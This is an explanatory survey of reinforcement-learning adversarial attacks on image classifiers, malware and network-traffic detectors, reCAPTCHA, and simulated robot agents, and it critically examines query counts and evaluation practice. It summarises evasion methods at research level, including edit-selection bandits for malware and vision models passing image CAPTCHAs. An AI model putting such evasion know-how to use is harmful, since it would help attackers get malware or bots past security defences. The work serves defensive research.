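Square Attack, the random search with coloured squares, starts a new search for every photograph. An amortised attack is trained once and then reuses what it learned on many inputs. The term "amortised" comes from accounting, where firms spread the cost of a machine over the years they will use it.

A reinforcement learning attack is amortised only if it reuses a trained agent across inputs. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) present RIBA, which trains a new agent for every image and discards it as soon as the label flips. They point out that training an agent in advance departs from the usual aim of black-box attacks, which is to attack each image independently with as few queries as possible. The two approaches require different ways of counting queries,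 and this difference causes most of the disagreement about whether reinforcement learning saves queries.

### An agent that chooses five numbers

To carry experience from one image to the next, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, trained a policy network that looks at an image and proposes a small change. They released a first version in March 2025, and a revised one appeared in the Findings of the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. The state at step $t$ is

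$$s_t = (x_t,\; y,\; Z(x_t)),$$

where $x_t$ is the image as altered so far, $y$ is its true label and $Z(x_t)$ is the victim's list of scores. The action names five features, each of them one colour value of one pixel, and says how far to move each:

$$a_t = \big((i_1,\delta_1), \ldots, (i_5,\delta_5)\big), \qquad |\delta_j| \le 0.05.$$

The images measure 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each action touches at most five of 3,072 numbers. (The first version used three features and a limit of 0.01.)

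Both rewards use the margin $f(x)$, the correct class's lead over its closest rival, which counts as zero once the label flips.

The first reward, RL Max Loss, is the fall in the margin, $f(x_t) - f(x_{t+1})$, and the attacker keeps the total change within a Euclidean length $\varepsilon$. The other, RL Min Norm, has no fixed limit but charges for distortion:

$$r_t = c\,\big[f(x_t) - f(x_{t+1})\big] + \lVert x_t - x_0\rVert_2 - \lVert x_{t+1} - x_0 \rVert_2.$$

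The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the margin and the distortion in the reward. With $c = 1$, a change that lowers the margin by 0.03 and increases the distortion by 0.01 receives a reward of 0.02.

After each proposal, the attacker queries the victim once and keeps the change only if the reward would be positive. Otherwise, the attacker discards the change and the agent receives no reward. If the change in the example had increased the distortion's norm by 0.05, RL Min Norm would have rejected it, but RL Max Loss would have kept it as long as the total stayed within $\varepsilon$.

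When the Max Loss rewards are summed over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate margins cancel, leaving $f(x_0) - f(x_T)$. Every successful attack ends with a margin of zero, so its undiscounted total is exactly $f(x_0)$ whether it took 50 queries or 1,000. Faster attacks get a higher return only because of the discount factor $\gamma$, which Domico and colleagues set to 0.99. At that value, a fall in the margin counts for about 37% as much if it comes 100 steps later.

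The keep-only-if-better rule also lets the attack succeed often before the agent has learned anything, because a policy that proposes random changes under that rule is already a random search, much like SimBA. In the first version, random policies fooled a ResNet-50 on 59.1% of images under Max Loss and 60.7% under Min Norm. Training for 5,000 episodes raised these rates to 75.0% and 86.6%, and cut the median number of queries per success from 1,001 to 554 under Max Loss and from 961 to 608 under Min Norm.

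The trained attacks also worked on new images. Domico and colleagues split the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into one half for training and one for testing. On the unseen half, Max Loss succeeded 75% of the time, the same as on the training half. Min Norm succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 87% on the training half.

For the CVPR version they added SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a vision transformer. They trained each agent with PPO for 1,200 updates and tested it on held-out images. Over training, success rose by up to 13.2% and queries per attack fell by up to 16.9%. The first version reported a 53.2% fall, but in median queries and with much smaller steps. Larger steps probably also help an untrained agent, which would leave it less to learn.

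### The comparison with Square Attack

Domico and colleagues report that a trained agent's success rate on unseen images is up to 17% higher than Square Attack's. The 17% comes from testing RL Min Norm against VGG-16 on SVHN, where the agent's changes had an average length of 0.42 and Square Attack's had an average length of 0.30. An attack that is allowed to change the image more should succeed more often, so the 17% reflects both a better search and a looser limit. When RL Max Loss is compared with Square Attack at equal distortion, the results are mixed.

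The first version has a subtler form of the same problem. Square Attack succeeded on 69.1% of images and the two trained agents on 82.2%, with nearly equal average distortion (0.425 and 0.411). But Square Attack ran with limits of 0.4 and 0.45, which average 0.425, so it evidently used its full limit on every image. The agents had more freedom, since Max Loss had a limit of 0.5 and Min Norm had none. They could make small changes to easy images and large changes to hard ones, which the average doesn't show. Square Attack with a limit of 0.5 would have been a better comparison.

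The average query counts in the CVPR version can mislead because they include only successful attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool 80 easy images in 200 queries per image, and one of them also fools 20 hard images in 2,000 queries per image. That attack averages 560 queries and the other averages 200, even though the other's failed attempts on the hard images probably used just as many queries. This convention puts whichever attack succeeds more often at a disadvantage, and here that is sometimes the agent.

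### When training pays for itself

None of these comparisons includes the queries that the agent used in training. Let $T$ now stand for that number, $q$ for the average queries per input of a plain search, and $q'$ for the average of the trained policy. Attacking $n$ inputs costs $nq$ by plain search and $T + nq'$ with the policy. The policy is cheaper overall when

$$T + nq' < nq, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n > \frac{T}{q - q'}.$$

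If $q'$ is not below $q$, training never saves queries overall, though it may still raise the success rate. Both averages should include failed attempts.

Domico and colleagues do not report $T$, but the first version of their paper lets us estimate it. Training ran for 5,000 episodes with one query per step. The median episode took about 1,279 queries at the start and 831 at the end, so 1,000 per episode is a fair guess and $T$ is about 5 million. On unseen images, the trained Max Loss agent needed a median of 515 queries, against 784 for Square Attack. Using medians in place of averages, the agent saves 269 queries per image, so it must attack about 18,600 images before it has saved as many queries as training used. The Min Norm agent needed 647 queries, which raises that number to about 36,500. Both numbers exceed the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

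Even that estimate may be too favourable to the agent. At the end of training it used 831 queries, more than Square Attack's 784, and at that rate it would never make up for the queries spent on training. The CVPR version's 1,200 updates suggest that training took a similar number of queries or far more. In the first version, PPO collected 4,096 steps for each update and ran 32 copies of the environment in parallel. If 4,096 is the total across all copies, 1,200 updates at the same setting take 4.9 million queries. If each copy collects that many, they take 157 million, and the break-even point for Max Loss rises to about 585,000 images.

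Choosing the settings also required queries. For each reward, Domico and colleagues compared 30 combinations of the number of features and the size of the change, and scored each combination after training. An attacker who repeated that search against a live service would need queries for all of those runs.

In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train an attacker against agents that control simulated robots from images. The attacker slightly alters every image the agent sees. Training took 800,000 queries to the victim agent, after which a generator network produced the alterations without any queries. By contrast, Square Attack used 202 queries per frame and SimBA used 400.

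| Trained attack | Plain search | Training queries | Saved per input | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domico and colleagues, Max Loss | Square Attack | about 5 million | 269 | 18,600 images |
| Domico and colleagues, Min Norm | Square Attack | about 5 million | 137 | 36,500 images |
| Huang and colleagues | Square Attack | 800,000 | 202 | 3,960 frames |
| Huang and colleagues | SimBA | 800,000 | 400 | 2,000 frames |

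A few thousand frames is not much for a robot that captures many every second, but an attacker would hardly have time to send 202 trial images between one frame and the next. The trained generator also did more damage. On a task where a simulated walker normally earns a reward of 944, Square Attack reduced the reward to 752, SimBA to 69 and the trained generator to 36.

The generator learned by following the gradient of a critic, not by trying out pixel changes as a reinforcement learner would. The critic was a second network trained to predict the victim's future reward from an altered image. Huang and colleagues also tested an older attack in which a reinforcement-learning policy chooses the change to every pixel. It used 4 million training queries and reduced the walker's reward only to 631. They blame the size of the action, about 20,000 numbers per frame, which is far too many to explore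 by trial. Domico and colleagues avoid this problem by letting their agent change only a few features at a time.

### RLAB and the cost of looking

*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes RLAB, an attack from a group at Hewlett Packard Enterprise that appears to need far fewer resources. RLAB divides the image into small square patches and distorts some of them with noise, blur, a change in brightness or dead pixels. Users can also supply their own distortions, so the platform can test a classifier against the faults a particular camera is likely to have.

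Each step runs as follows:

1. Apply a little distortion to every patch and measure how far the probability of the correct class moves. Do the same for removing earlier distortion.
2. Rank the patches by the result, and give the agent the rankings, the class probabilities and the recent size of the total change.
3. The agent picks how many patches to distort from the top of one list, and how many to restore from the top of the other.
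4. Reward the agent for the shift of probability away from the correct class, divided by the increase in distortion.

The agent therefore chooses only how many patches to alter, since the rankings determine which ones. By restoring patches, it can undo changes that turn out to be poor. The agent learns by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Sarkar and colleagues trained it on 80% of ImageNet's validation images and tested it on the rest. Against ResNet-50, it succeeded every time and used an average of 178 queries. They report an average of 401 for Square Attack.

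The problem is the number of queries the first step needs. The best results used patches of two by two pixels, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 12,544 of them. If the victim has to score each altered patch separately, as the description implies, one sweep takes 12,544 queries, more than three times the budget of 3,500. The reported 178 can't include these queries and seems to count steps, so an average attack would need about 2.2 million queries. Sarkar and colleagues call the sweep inexpensive because a graphics card processes all the patches in parallel. That is true for someone testing their own model, but a customer of an online service would pay for every query. Larger patches shorten the sweep (patches of 32 by 32 leave only 49 to test), but the average distortion then rises from 2.48 to 63.45.

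Training adds to the query count. One pass over 80% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, at 178 steps per image, takes about 7 million steps. Even if a whole sweep counted as one query, RLAB would need to attack about 32,000 images before it used fewer queries in total than Square Attack.

RLAB doesn't need the fewest queries in every comparison either. *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier report on the same method by Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, found that RLAB needed 98 queries against VGG-16, while an existing attack, CG-Attack, needed 77. The 401 queries for Square Attack apply to a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. With a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel value, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed only 73 on the same architecture, but the two limits allow such different changes that neither number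 shows which search is better.

### Tuning and image size

Some of the apparent advantage of learning may come from careful tuning. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) kept Square Attack but trained two tiny networks to choose the size and colour of each square. They compared this with two hand-designed schedules from earlier papers. On an ImageNet classifier trained to resist attacks, 50.6% of images survived 500 queries under the original schedule, 45.2% under the other hand-designed one and 43.3% with the learned networks. Switching to the other hand-designed schedule therefore gave most of the gain without any learning. A trained agent that beats Square Attack by a few points at one setting may not beat it at a better one.

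RIBA illustrates the same thing from the attacker's side. Krone and colleagues tuned all its settings on one CIFAR-10 classifier. Taking the logarithm of the victim's probabilities in the reward was enough to cut the average number of queries from 579 to 107. Square Attack, run with its suggested settings, needed 147. On ImageNet, with almost no further tuning, RIBA needed more queries on average than Square Attack.

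| Victim | RIBA, average | Square Attack, average | RIBA, median | Square Attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 107 | 147 | 50 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 239 | 221 | 66 | 31 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 311 | 204 | 79 | 102 |

RIBA retrains for each image, so its results do not apply directly to amortised attacks, but they suggest that findings on small images may not carry over to larger ones. Domico and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Changing five of the 3,072 features in those images may be a sensible action, but changing five of the 268,203 in an Inception-v3 input would have almost no effect. An agent that changed more features in each action would run into the exploration problem that Huang and colleagues describe.

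### Training on a substitute

The attacker could avoid querying the victim during training by training on another model. Domico and colleagues suggest this in a footnote, along with querying the victim slowly enough to escape notice. In the break-even formula, $T$ includes only queries to the victim, so training on another model would reduce it to zero, and a policy that saves any queries at all would break even on the first image.

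Yatsura and colleagues showed that this can work. They trained their two networks on a single CIFAR-10 classifier of their own, with full access to its gradients. Judging by their settings (1,000 images, 1,000 queries each, ten passes), training took about 10 million queries, none of them to a victim model. The networks then improved the attack on 16 other CIFAR-10 classifiers by an average of 4.3 percentage points at 500 queries and 0.4 at 5,000. They also helped on ImageNet, where targeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 failed on 12.1% of images after 5,000 queries, down from 34.4%.

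An agent like Domico and colleagues' might not transfer as well to other classifiers, because a policy that takes pixels as input can learn weaknesses specific to one classifier, and these may be useless against the next. The networks that Yatsura and colleagues trained take as input how much of the query budget has been used and how often recent squares have helped, rather than the image, and those numbers mean much the same for any victim model.

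An attacker with a substitute model can also use it in other ways. Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge. For example, a newer attack that drew its search directions from substitute models had beaten Square Attack, which uses none. But the newer attack did significantly worse than their own combination, which tries substitutes first and falls back on Square Attack. A policy trained on substitutes would have to beat that combination, or the surrogate search of Cai and colleagues, which fooled three ImageNet classifiers with between two and three queries per image.

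## Attacks on malware detectors and CAPTCHAs, where the input must keep working

A photograph with slightly altered pixels still shows the same thing, but Song, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *MAB-MALWARE* that altering a single byte can make a Windows program invalid or stop it from doing what its author intended. An attacker therefore can't get malware past a detector by changing every byte in whichever direction lowers the detector's score.

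Many detectors first reduce a file to a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests, and then classify the list. Even a perfect gradient shows only which features to change, and there may be no working program with the resulting list. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) call this the inverse mapping problem in *REPLICANT*.

Attackers therefore choose from a fixed list of edits that should not change the program's behaviour, such as adding material that the program never uses. The requirement that the program still work replaces the distance limit $\varepsilon$, because no person compares the bytes before and after. Each edit changes the file that the next edit applies to, so the attacker must make a sequence of choices, which is the kind of problem reinforcement learning was designed for.

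### A game against the detector

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) treats evading a malware detector as a game. The agent receives a summary of a malware file in 2,350 numbers and picks a type of edit. The software fills in the details of the edit at random and submits the new file to the detector. If the detector labels it harmless, the agent gets a reward of 10 and the game ends. Otherwise the reward is 0, and the agent loses if the file is still detected after ten edits.

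The target was a static detector, which examines files without running them. It used decision trees trained on 100,000 files, and caught about 90% of malware while raising false alarms on about 1% of harmless files. The agent received only the detector's labels. Anderson and colleagues trained one agent on each of four malware collections, with 50,000 edits per agent, and tested each agent on 200 unseen files. As a control, they applied random edits from the same set.

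| Malware collection | Evasion, trained agent | Evasion, random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

With 200 files per collection, chance alone could easily produce gaps of one to three percentage points. The agent did learn a little, since its successful attacks on the Virut and BrowseFox files typically took fewer edits than the random ones. But its summary of each file used the same features as the detector, an advantage that a real attacker would probably lack. Rewards were also rare, with only 619 of the 50,000 edits earning one in training on the Virut files.

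Anderson and colleagues then uploaded edited files to VirusTotal, a website that runs each file through dozens of antivirus engines. For the mixed malware, the agent's edits reduced the median number of engines that flagged a file from 54 out of 65 to 26. Random edits reduced it to 16, and on the other three collections neither method was consistently better. So the attack partly carried over to engines the agent had not trained against, but what it had learned about its target detector had little to do with this. The engines on VirusTotal are also only parts of the products that customers install.

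Finally, Anderson and colleagues added 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the detector's training data and retrained it. The agent's success rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about eight files, but the agent had not trained against the new detector. The editing software had also left recognisable traces in the files, so they warn that a retrained detector may learn to spot the software instead of the malware.

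They also ran ten of the evasive files and found that two no longer worked. A broken file that gets past a detector counts as an evasion in the statistics but is useless to an attacker.

### The bandit objection

Song and colleagues argued that the agent learned so little because the problem is hardly sequential. Two edits to different parts of a file usually give the same result in either order. With ten kinds of edit and ten moves, there are ten billion possible sequences, but if the edits act independently, the attacker only has to learn ten success rates.

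That simpler problem is a multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown odds and must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the ones that have paid out. There are no states, so nothing the gambler does changes the odds on the next play.

Song and colleagues used a standard method for this, called Thompson sampling. For each edit the attacker counts the successes $s$ and failures $f$ so far, and describes the edit's unknown success rate $\theta$ by a probability distribution:

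$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+f).$$

Before each move, the attacker draws one random value from every edit's distribution and chooses the edit with the highest draw. An edit with three successes and one failure has an average draw of $4/6$, or 0.67. An untried edit's draw is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so it is higher than the first edit's a third of the time. Edits that keep failing get lower draws over time, so the attacker gradually stops choosing them.

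Song and colleagues also treated an edit and the content it inserts as a single option, so that content that had worked once could be reused. After a file evaded detection, they removed its edits one at a time to find which ones the evasion depended on, and gave credit only to those. Anderson's agent had no such step, so if nine useless edits preceded a useful one, it could learn to value all ten.

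Song and colleagues ran their tests on 5,000 malware files and two research detectors. The bandit evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, with 97.7% of files, and EMBER, a decision-tree detector, with 74.4%. In the same tests, Anderson's method did no better than random edits. When every method used Song and colleagues' edits, the bandit clearly outperformed random choice. A tree search, which unlike the bandit keeps track of states, barely outperformed it.

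Only the bandit reused successful content and ignored redundant edits, so the comparison with tree search doesn't show that states are useless. A learner with states and both of those features might have done just as well. A better argument for the bandit is that most successful files needed only one or two edits, which leaves little to learn about the order of edits.

The edits also differed in how often they left files working. Song and colleagues ran files in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, after a single edit. Only 93 of 253 files edited with Anderson's tools still behaved as before, compared with 217 of 225 edited with their own.

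The bandit had lower success rates in another test. *Evading Deep Learning-Based Malware Detectors via Obfuscation* (2024) reports that the same attack, run on 3,456 other malware files, evaded MalConv about 51% of the time and EMBER apparently 11% of the time.

### Commercial antivirus products

Song and colleagues also attacked the static scanners of three commercial products, evading them with 32% to 48% of files. The bandit beat random edits by eight or nine percentage points on two of the products, but random edits had matched it on the third by the end. More than 80% of the files that evaded one research detector also evaded the other, but less than 7% carried over between research detectors and commercial products. Anderson's VirusTotal results had looked more promising for attackers.

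Malware that gets past a static scanner can still be caught, because most products also watch what a program does when it runs. Song and colleagues tested this by running 30 edited ransomware files against three products. Two blocked the files when they started to run. The third let all 30 encrypt the machine's files while it was offline, but detected every one when it was connected to its vendor's servers.

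Reported evasion rates for commercial products vary widely. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) lists one reinforcement-learning attack that evaded a research detector 53.84% of the time but leading antivirus engines 2.31% of the time on average, and another that evaded a commercial product 70% of the time. These attacks used different files, edits and products, so their evasion rates are weak evidence about which learning method is best.

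Some researchers think the sequence of edits matters more against commercial products than against research detectors. *MalwareTotal*, presented in 2024, notes that commercial products combine several detection methods, and that files which fool a single model often fail against them. An attack may then need several different edits that work together, in which case the evidence from one-edit evasions no longer applies.

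### A test with the same edits for everyone

McFadden and colleagues tested this more directly, on Android apps. They gave every attacker the same set of edits, which only add harmless material, and 20 queries per file to a detector that returned labels. The attackers learned on substitute detectors trained on separate data. The study covered 1,764 combinations of substitute and victim, drawn from seven kinds of detector, three feature lists and two training periods.

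Their own agent, trained with PPO, uses the app's current features to decide whether to edit the app again or submit it. It receives a large reward for evasion and a small penalty for each edit and each failed query. The other attackers include a version of Song and colleagues' bandit and four earlier reinforcement-learning designs, all adapted from Windows.

| Attacker | Evasion rate | Average queries |
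|---|---|---|
| McFadden and colleagues' agent | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Earlier PPO design | 73.2% | 8.5 |
| Bandit | 71.2% | 9.0 |
| Three deep Q-learning designs | 56.6% to 59.7% | 11.0 to 12.6 |
| Random edits | 59.4% | 10.4 |

Random edits again did about as well as three of the learned policies. The bandit did 12 percentage points better than random edits, and the best agent did 8 points better than the bandit. Most of the gain from learning therefore came without using states, though the states seem to have helped too.

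The agent's advantage over the bandit varied widely between detectors. A linear detector adds up a fixed weight for each feature, so an edit has nearly the same effect whatever came before it, as the bandit assumes. When the substitute was of the same type as the victim, the bandit evaded a standard linear detector 98.0% of the time, compared with 99.1% for the agent. Against a random forest, whose decision trees test features in combination, the bandit managed 76.2% and the agent 93.3%. The agent led by more than 20 percentage points on two of the four neural-network detectors and by less than five on the other two.

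The comparison still isn't quite fair, because the attackers had different amounts of training. McFadden and colleagues trained their agent for 25,000 episodes and the three deep Q-learning designs for 1,000 each. The earlier PPO design came within six points of the winner after only 6,144 steps. Longer training might have closed some of the gaps. Their agent also had an advantage over the bandit because it could choose when to query.

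Like Yatsura and colleagues' attack, this amortised attack was trained on substitute models, so training required no queries to the victim. Against victims it had not trained on, the policy succeeded 78.8% of the time. Files already modified to fool the substitute evaded the victim only 43.3% of the time, but each file had one try, while the policy had up to 20. On average, the policy needed about three queries to exceed the files' success rate.

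McFadden and colleagues calculated how each edit changed the detector's features and relied on the design of the edits to keep the apps working. Since supposedly safe edits broke many files in the Windows experiments, the share of usable malware could be lower than 78.8%.

### Retraining against a changing menu

Defenders have had more success with retraining since 2018, mainly by repeating it. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly attacked a detector with MAB-Malware and retrained it on the evasive files. In tests on three malware families, detectors retrained only once often remained vulnerable, with evasion rates as high as 90%, but repeated rounds reduced evasion to between 0 and 1.89%.

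McFadden and colleagues got a similar result on Android with 15 rounds. This time they gave the attackers full access to the detector, and their agent still evaded it only 9.9% of the time. An older attack that the detector had not trained against succeeded 16.3% of the time. The training also made the detector less accurate on ordinary apps. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month.

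Then they retrained detectors using only half of the available edits. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one that could use all the edits succeeded 91.3% of the time. The detectors had evidently learned to resist particular edits, and most of that resistance didn't carry over to new ones. Jurečková and colleagues' near-perfect results come from an attacker that always had the same set of edits, so those results probably overstate how safe the detectors would be in use.

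### Network traffic

Network-intrusion detectors look for malicious traffic, such as messages between a hacked computer and the person controlling it. Many classify traffic by its size and timing, without examining its contents. Apruzzese and colleagues showed in 2020 that a reinforcement learner could disguise malicious traffic by changing one feature at a time. The only feedback it received was whether each attempt had evaded the detector.

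Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, questioned why an attacker would look for small changes. Encryption, compression and alternative protocols can transform the pattern of the traffic with almost no effort, provided that enough information still gets through. They therefore trained an agent to make the whole change in one step. The agent takes the original traffic into account but has no sequence of actions to learn, so the problem is closer to a bandit problem than to Anderson's game. In favourable conditions, a single round of retraining stopped attacks that used small changes, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues did not expect such a defence to last once attackers could change the traffic freely.

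Some attacks can keep working but do less damage. Slowing a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, for example, makes it less suspicious but also less harmful. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds this trade-off into the reward. The agent is rewarded when more of the traffic gets through and penalised slightly for every change, with a further penalty if the attack becomes less effective. The agent chooses where to make a change, and a second network, trained on ordinary traffic, fills in a realistic pattern there.

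The only feedback was whether the detector blocked the traffic. Liu and colleagues report a success rate above 96.65% against six detectors in 80 scenarios, with at most ten changes each time. Their results include detectors that earlier work had hardened against evasion, some with mathematical guarantees. Such guarantees generally cover only a specified set of changes, so an attacker who makes other changes can evade the detector even if the proof is correct.

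### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from automated programs. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, works in the background and gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means "very likely human". The website decides what score is high enough.

*Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning* (Akrout, Feriani and Akrout, 2019) treats the visitor's mouse movement as a path on a grid. The state is the pointer's position, and the agent can move up, down, left or right until it reaches a button and clicks. The reward is the score Google returns at the end. The agent, trained with the basic policy-gradient method on a 100 by 100 grid, scored 0.9 in 97.4% of 1,000 test runs. For a screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the attack split the route into smaller grids and reused the same policy, which succeeded 96.7% of the time.

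The pointer's path did affect the score. When the pointer jumped ten pixels at a time, the system classified the agent as a bot in more than 20% of runs. reCAPTCHA also used other signals. Akrout and colleagues found that a browser controlled by automation software got low scores even when a person was using it. Connecting through the anonymity network Tor gave a score of about 0.3, and being logged in to a Google account raised the score. They chose a set-up that avoided the low scores caused by automation software and Tor, so the 97.4% applies to mouse movement when the rest of the visit already looks normal.

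It is also unclear whether the agent needed to learn anything, because crossing an empty grid is easy to program by hand and Akrout and colleagues give no results for a simple scripted path. They tested visits to one page and left for future work whether Google would notice the same pattern across several pages.

CAPTCHA solving has since moved towards general vision models. When v3's result for a visitor is inconclusive, a website can fall back on an image test, in which the visitor picks out the squares that contain, say, a bus. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, attacked these tests with free vision models that ran on an ordinary laptop and had no training on CAPTCHAs. The models passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions. Each session used a fresh browser with no account or history, so that a good reputation could not let it skip the images.

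The models solved only 58% of individual tests with one type of image grid and 43.5% with the other. Sessions presumably succeeded more often because they allowed several attempts. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 94% of the time.

In 2016, a program by Sivakorn and other colleagues solved about 71% of these image tests, and later researchers got close to 100% with a model partly trained on some 14,000 labelled pictures. The 2026 attack needs no such training, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb showed that a person who cannot program could pass the tests by giving an AI assistant instructions in plain language. The models find the buses and bicycles as the test requires, so the attack does not depend on a weakness in Google's system that retraining could remove.

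## Adversarial policies: beating an agent by acting in its environment

Unlike a malware detector, which classifies one file at a time, a robot, a driverless car or a game-playing program acts repeatedly on what it observes, and each action affects what it observes next. An attacker can make such an agent fail by tampering with its observations, for instance by altering a camera image before it reaches the agent's network. An attacker can also leave the observations accurate and make the agent act badly by taking ordinary actions in the same environment. An adversarial policy is a policy trained to do this to one particular victim.

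### Tampering with observations

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack on image classifiers, to policies that play four Atari games. The method needs a correct label, which a video game frame lacks, so they assumed that the policy was good, treated its preferred action as correct, and altered each frame to make that action less likely.

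On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Saving the frame as an ordinary image file would round such a change away, so the attacker has to change the unrounded numbers inside the program. Another version changed a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, this added a fake ball below the real one, and the program missed the real ball.

These attacks used the victim's gradients, but changes computed on a different policy for the same game also lowered the score substantially in most games, even when that policy came from a different training algorithm. The method has since become a way to look for faults before deployment, and *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies, describes this use.

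The 2017 attack tries to spoil the current action, whether or not that action matters for the final score. An attacker that learns can save its effort for the moments that matter. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows that when the agent's policy is fixed, there is an optimal way to alter its observations, and that reinforcement learning can look for it. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents that use visual world models, writes the objective of one such attacker as

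$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \delta_t \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $r_t$ is the victim's reward at step $t$, $\delta_t$ is the change to its observation, and $\phi$ stands for the weights of the attacker's policy.

These attacks require access to the data on its way from the sensors to the network. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that real attackers rarely have that access. A pedestrian or another driver can change what a car's camera records only by acting in the street, and cannot make a building disappear. A trader can send orders that show up in a rival's market data, but cannot edit anyone else's orders.

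### The victim as part of the environment

Gleave and colleagues asked whether an attacker could beat an agent through its actions alone. They model the situation as a two-player Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process (MDP) to a second player. The next state depends on both players' actions, and each player has its own reward. Such games are usually harder to solve than an MDP because the other player may adapt, so a response that works now may fail later.

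A deployed victim does not adapt. If its policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, the attacker can average over the victim's actions:

$$P_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

Here $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's action and $a_\nu$ the victim's. The left-hand side involves only the attacker, who therefore faces an ordinary MDP in which the victim is part of the environment. The attacker doesn't know $\pi_\nu$, so it can't compute the sum, but algorithms such as PPO need only the results of play.

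Rock-paper-scissors shows what the reduction achieves. When both players adapt, neither has a single best move. But suppose the victim has a fixed strategy of playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, paper then earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors earns −0.25. A learner that sees only results will settle on paper. The fair value of the game is 0, so this victim's exploitability, the amount by which the best possible opponent beats the fair value, is 0.25. In a complicated game the learner may not find the best reply, so a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

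The reduction is exact only if the victim's action depends on the current state alone. Most of the victims Gleave and colleagues attacked had networks with memory that the attacker could not observe, so part of the state was hidden. The reduction also fails if the victim keeps learning. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

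### Four games between simulated robots

The victims came from a collection of simulated robots that Trapit Bansal and four co-authors had released. They had trained the robots by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Each robot observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

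| Game | How a player wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner crosses a line, or the blocker prevents it | 1 |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker scores, or the goalie prevents it | 3 |
| Sumo Humans | The opponent falls first | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies | 4 |

Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. As with the image attacks, tuning took additional computation, because they tried 100 random combinations of settings on two of the games. They trained five adversaries per victim and ran the best one in 1,000 games.

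In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but collapsed into a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalies in Kick and Defend never stood up either, and they beat the typical victim more often than normal goalies did.

In Sumo Humans, a player that lies down loses at once. The adversary instead knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims it won only 62% and 45% of the time, less than normal opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule that gave a draw to a player who fell before any contact. Under the original rule, the victims had been under less pressure to stay upright on their own. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants.

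### Exploiting a weakness or playing better

An adversary might have a high win rate only because its victims fail against any opponent that behaves strangely. Gleave and colleagues tested this with one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so unusual behaviour alone was not enough to win there. In Kick and Defend they won as much as 30% to 50% of games, which suggests that the kickers often fail on their own. The evidence for a true adversarial effect is therefore much stronger in You Shall Not Pass than in Kick and Defend.

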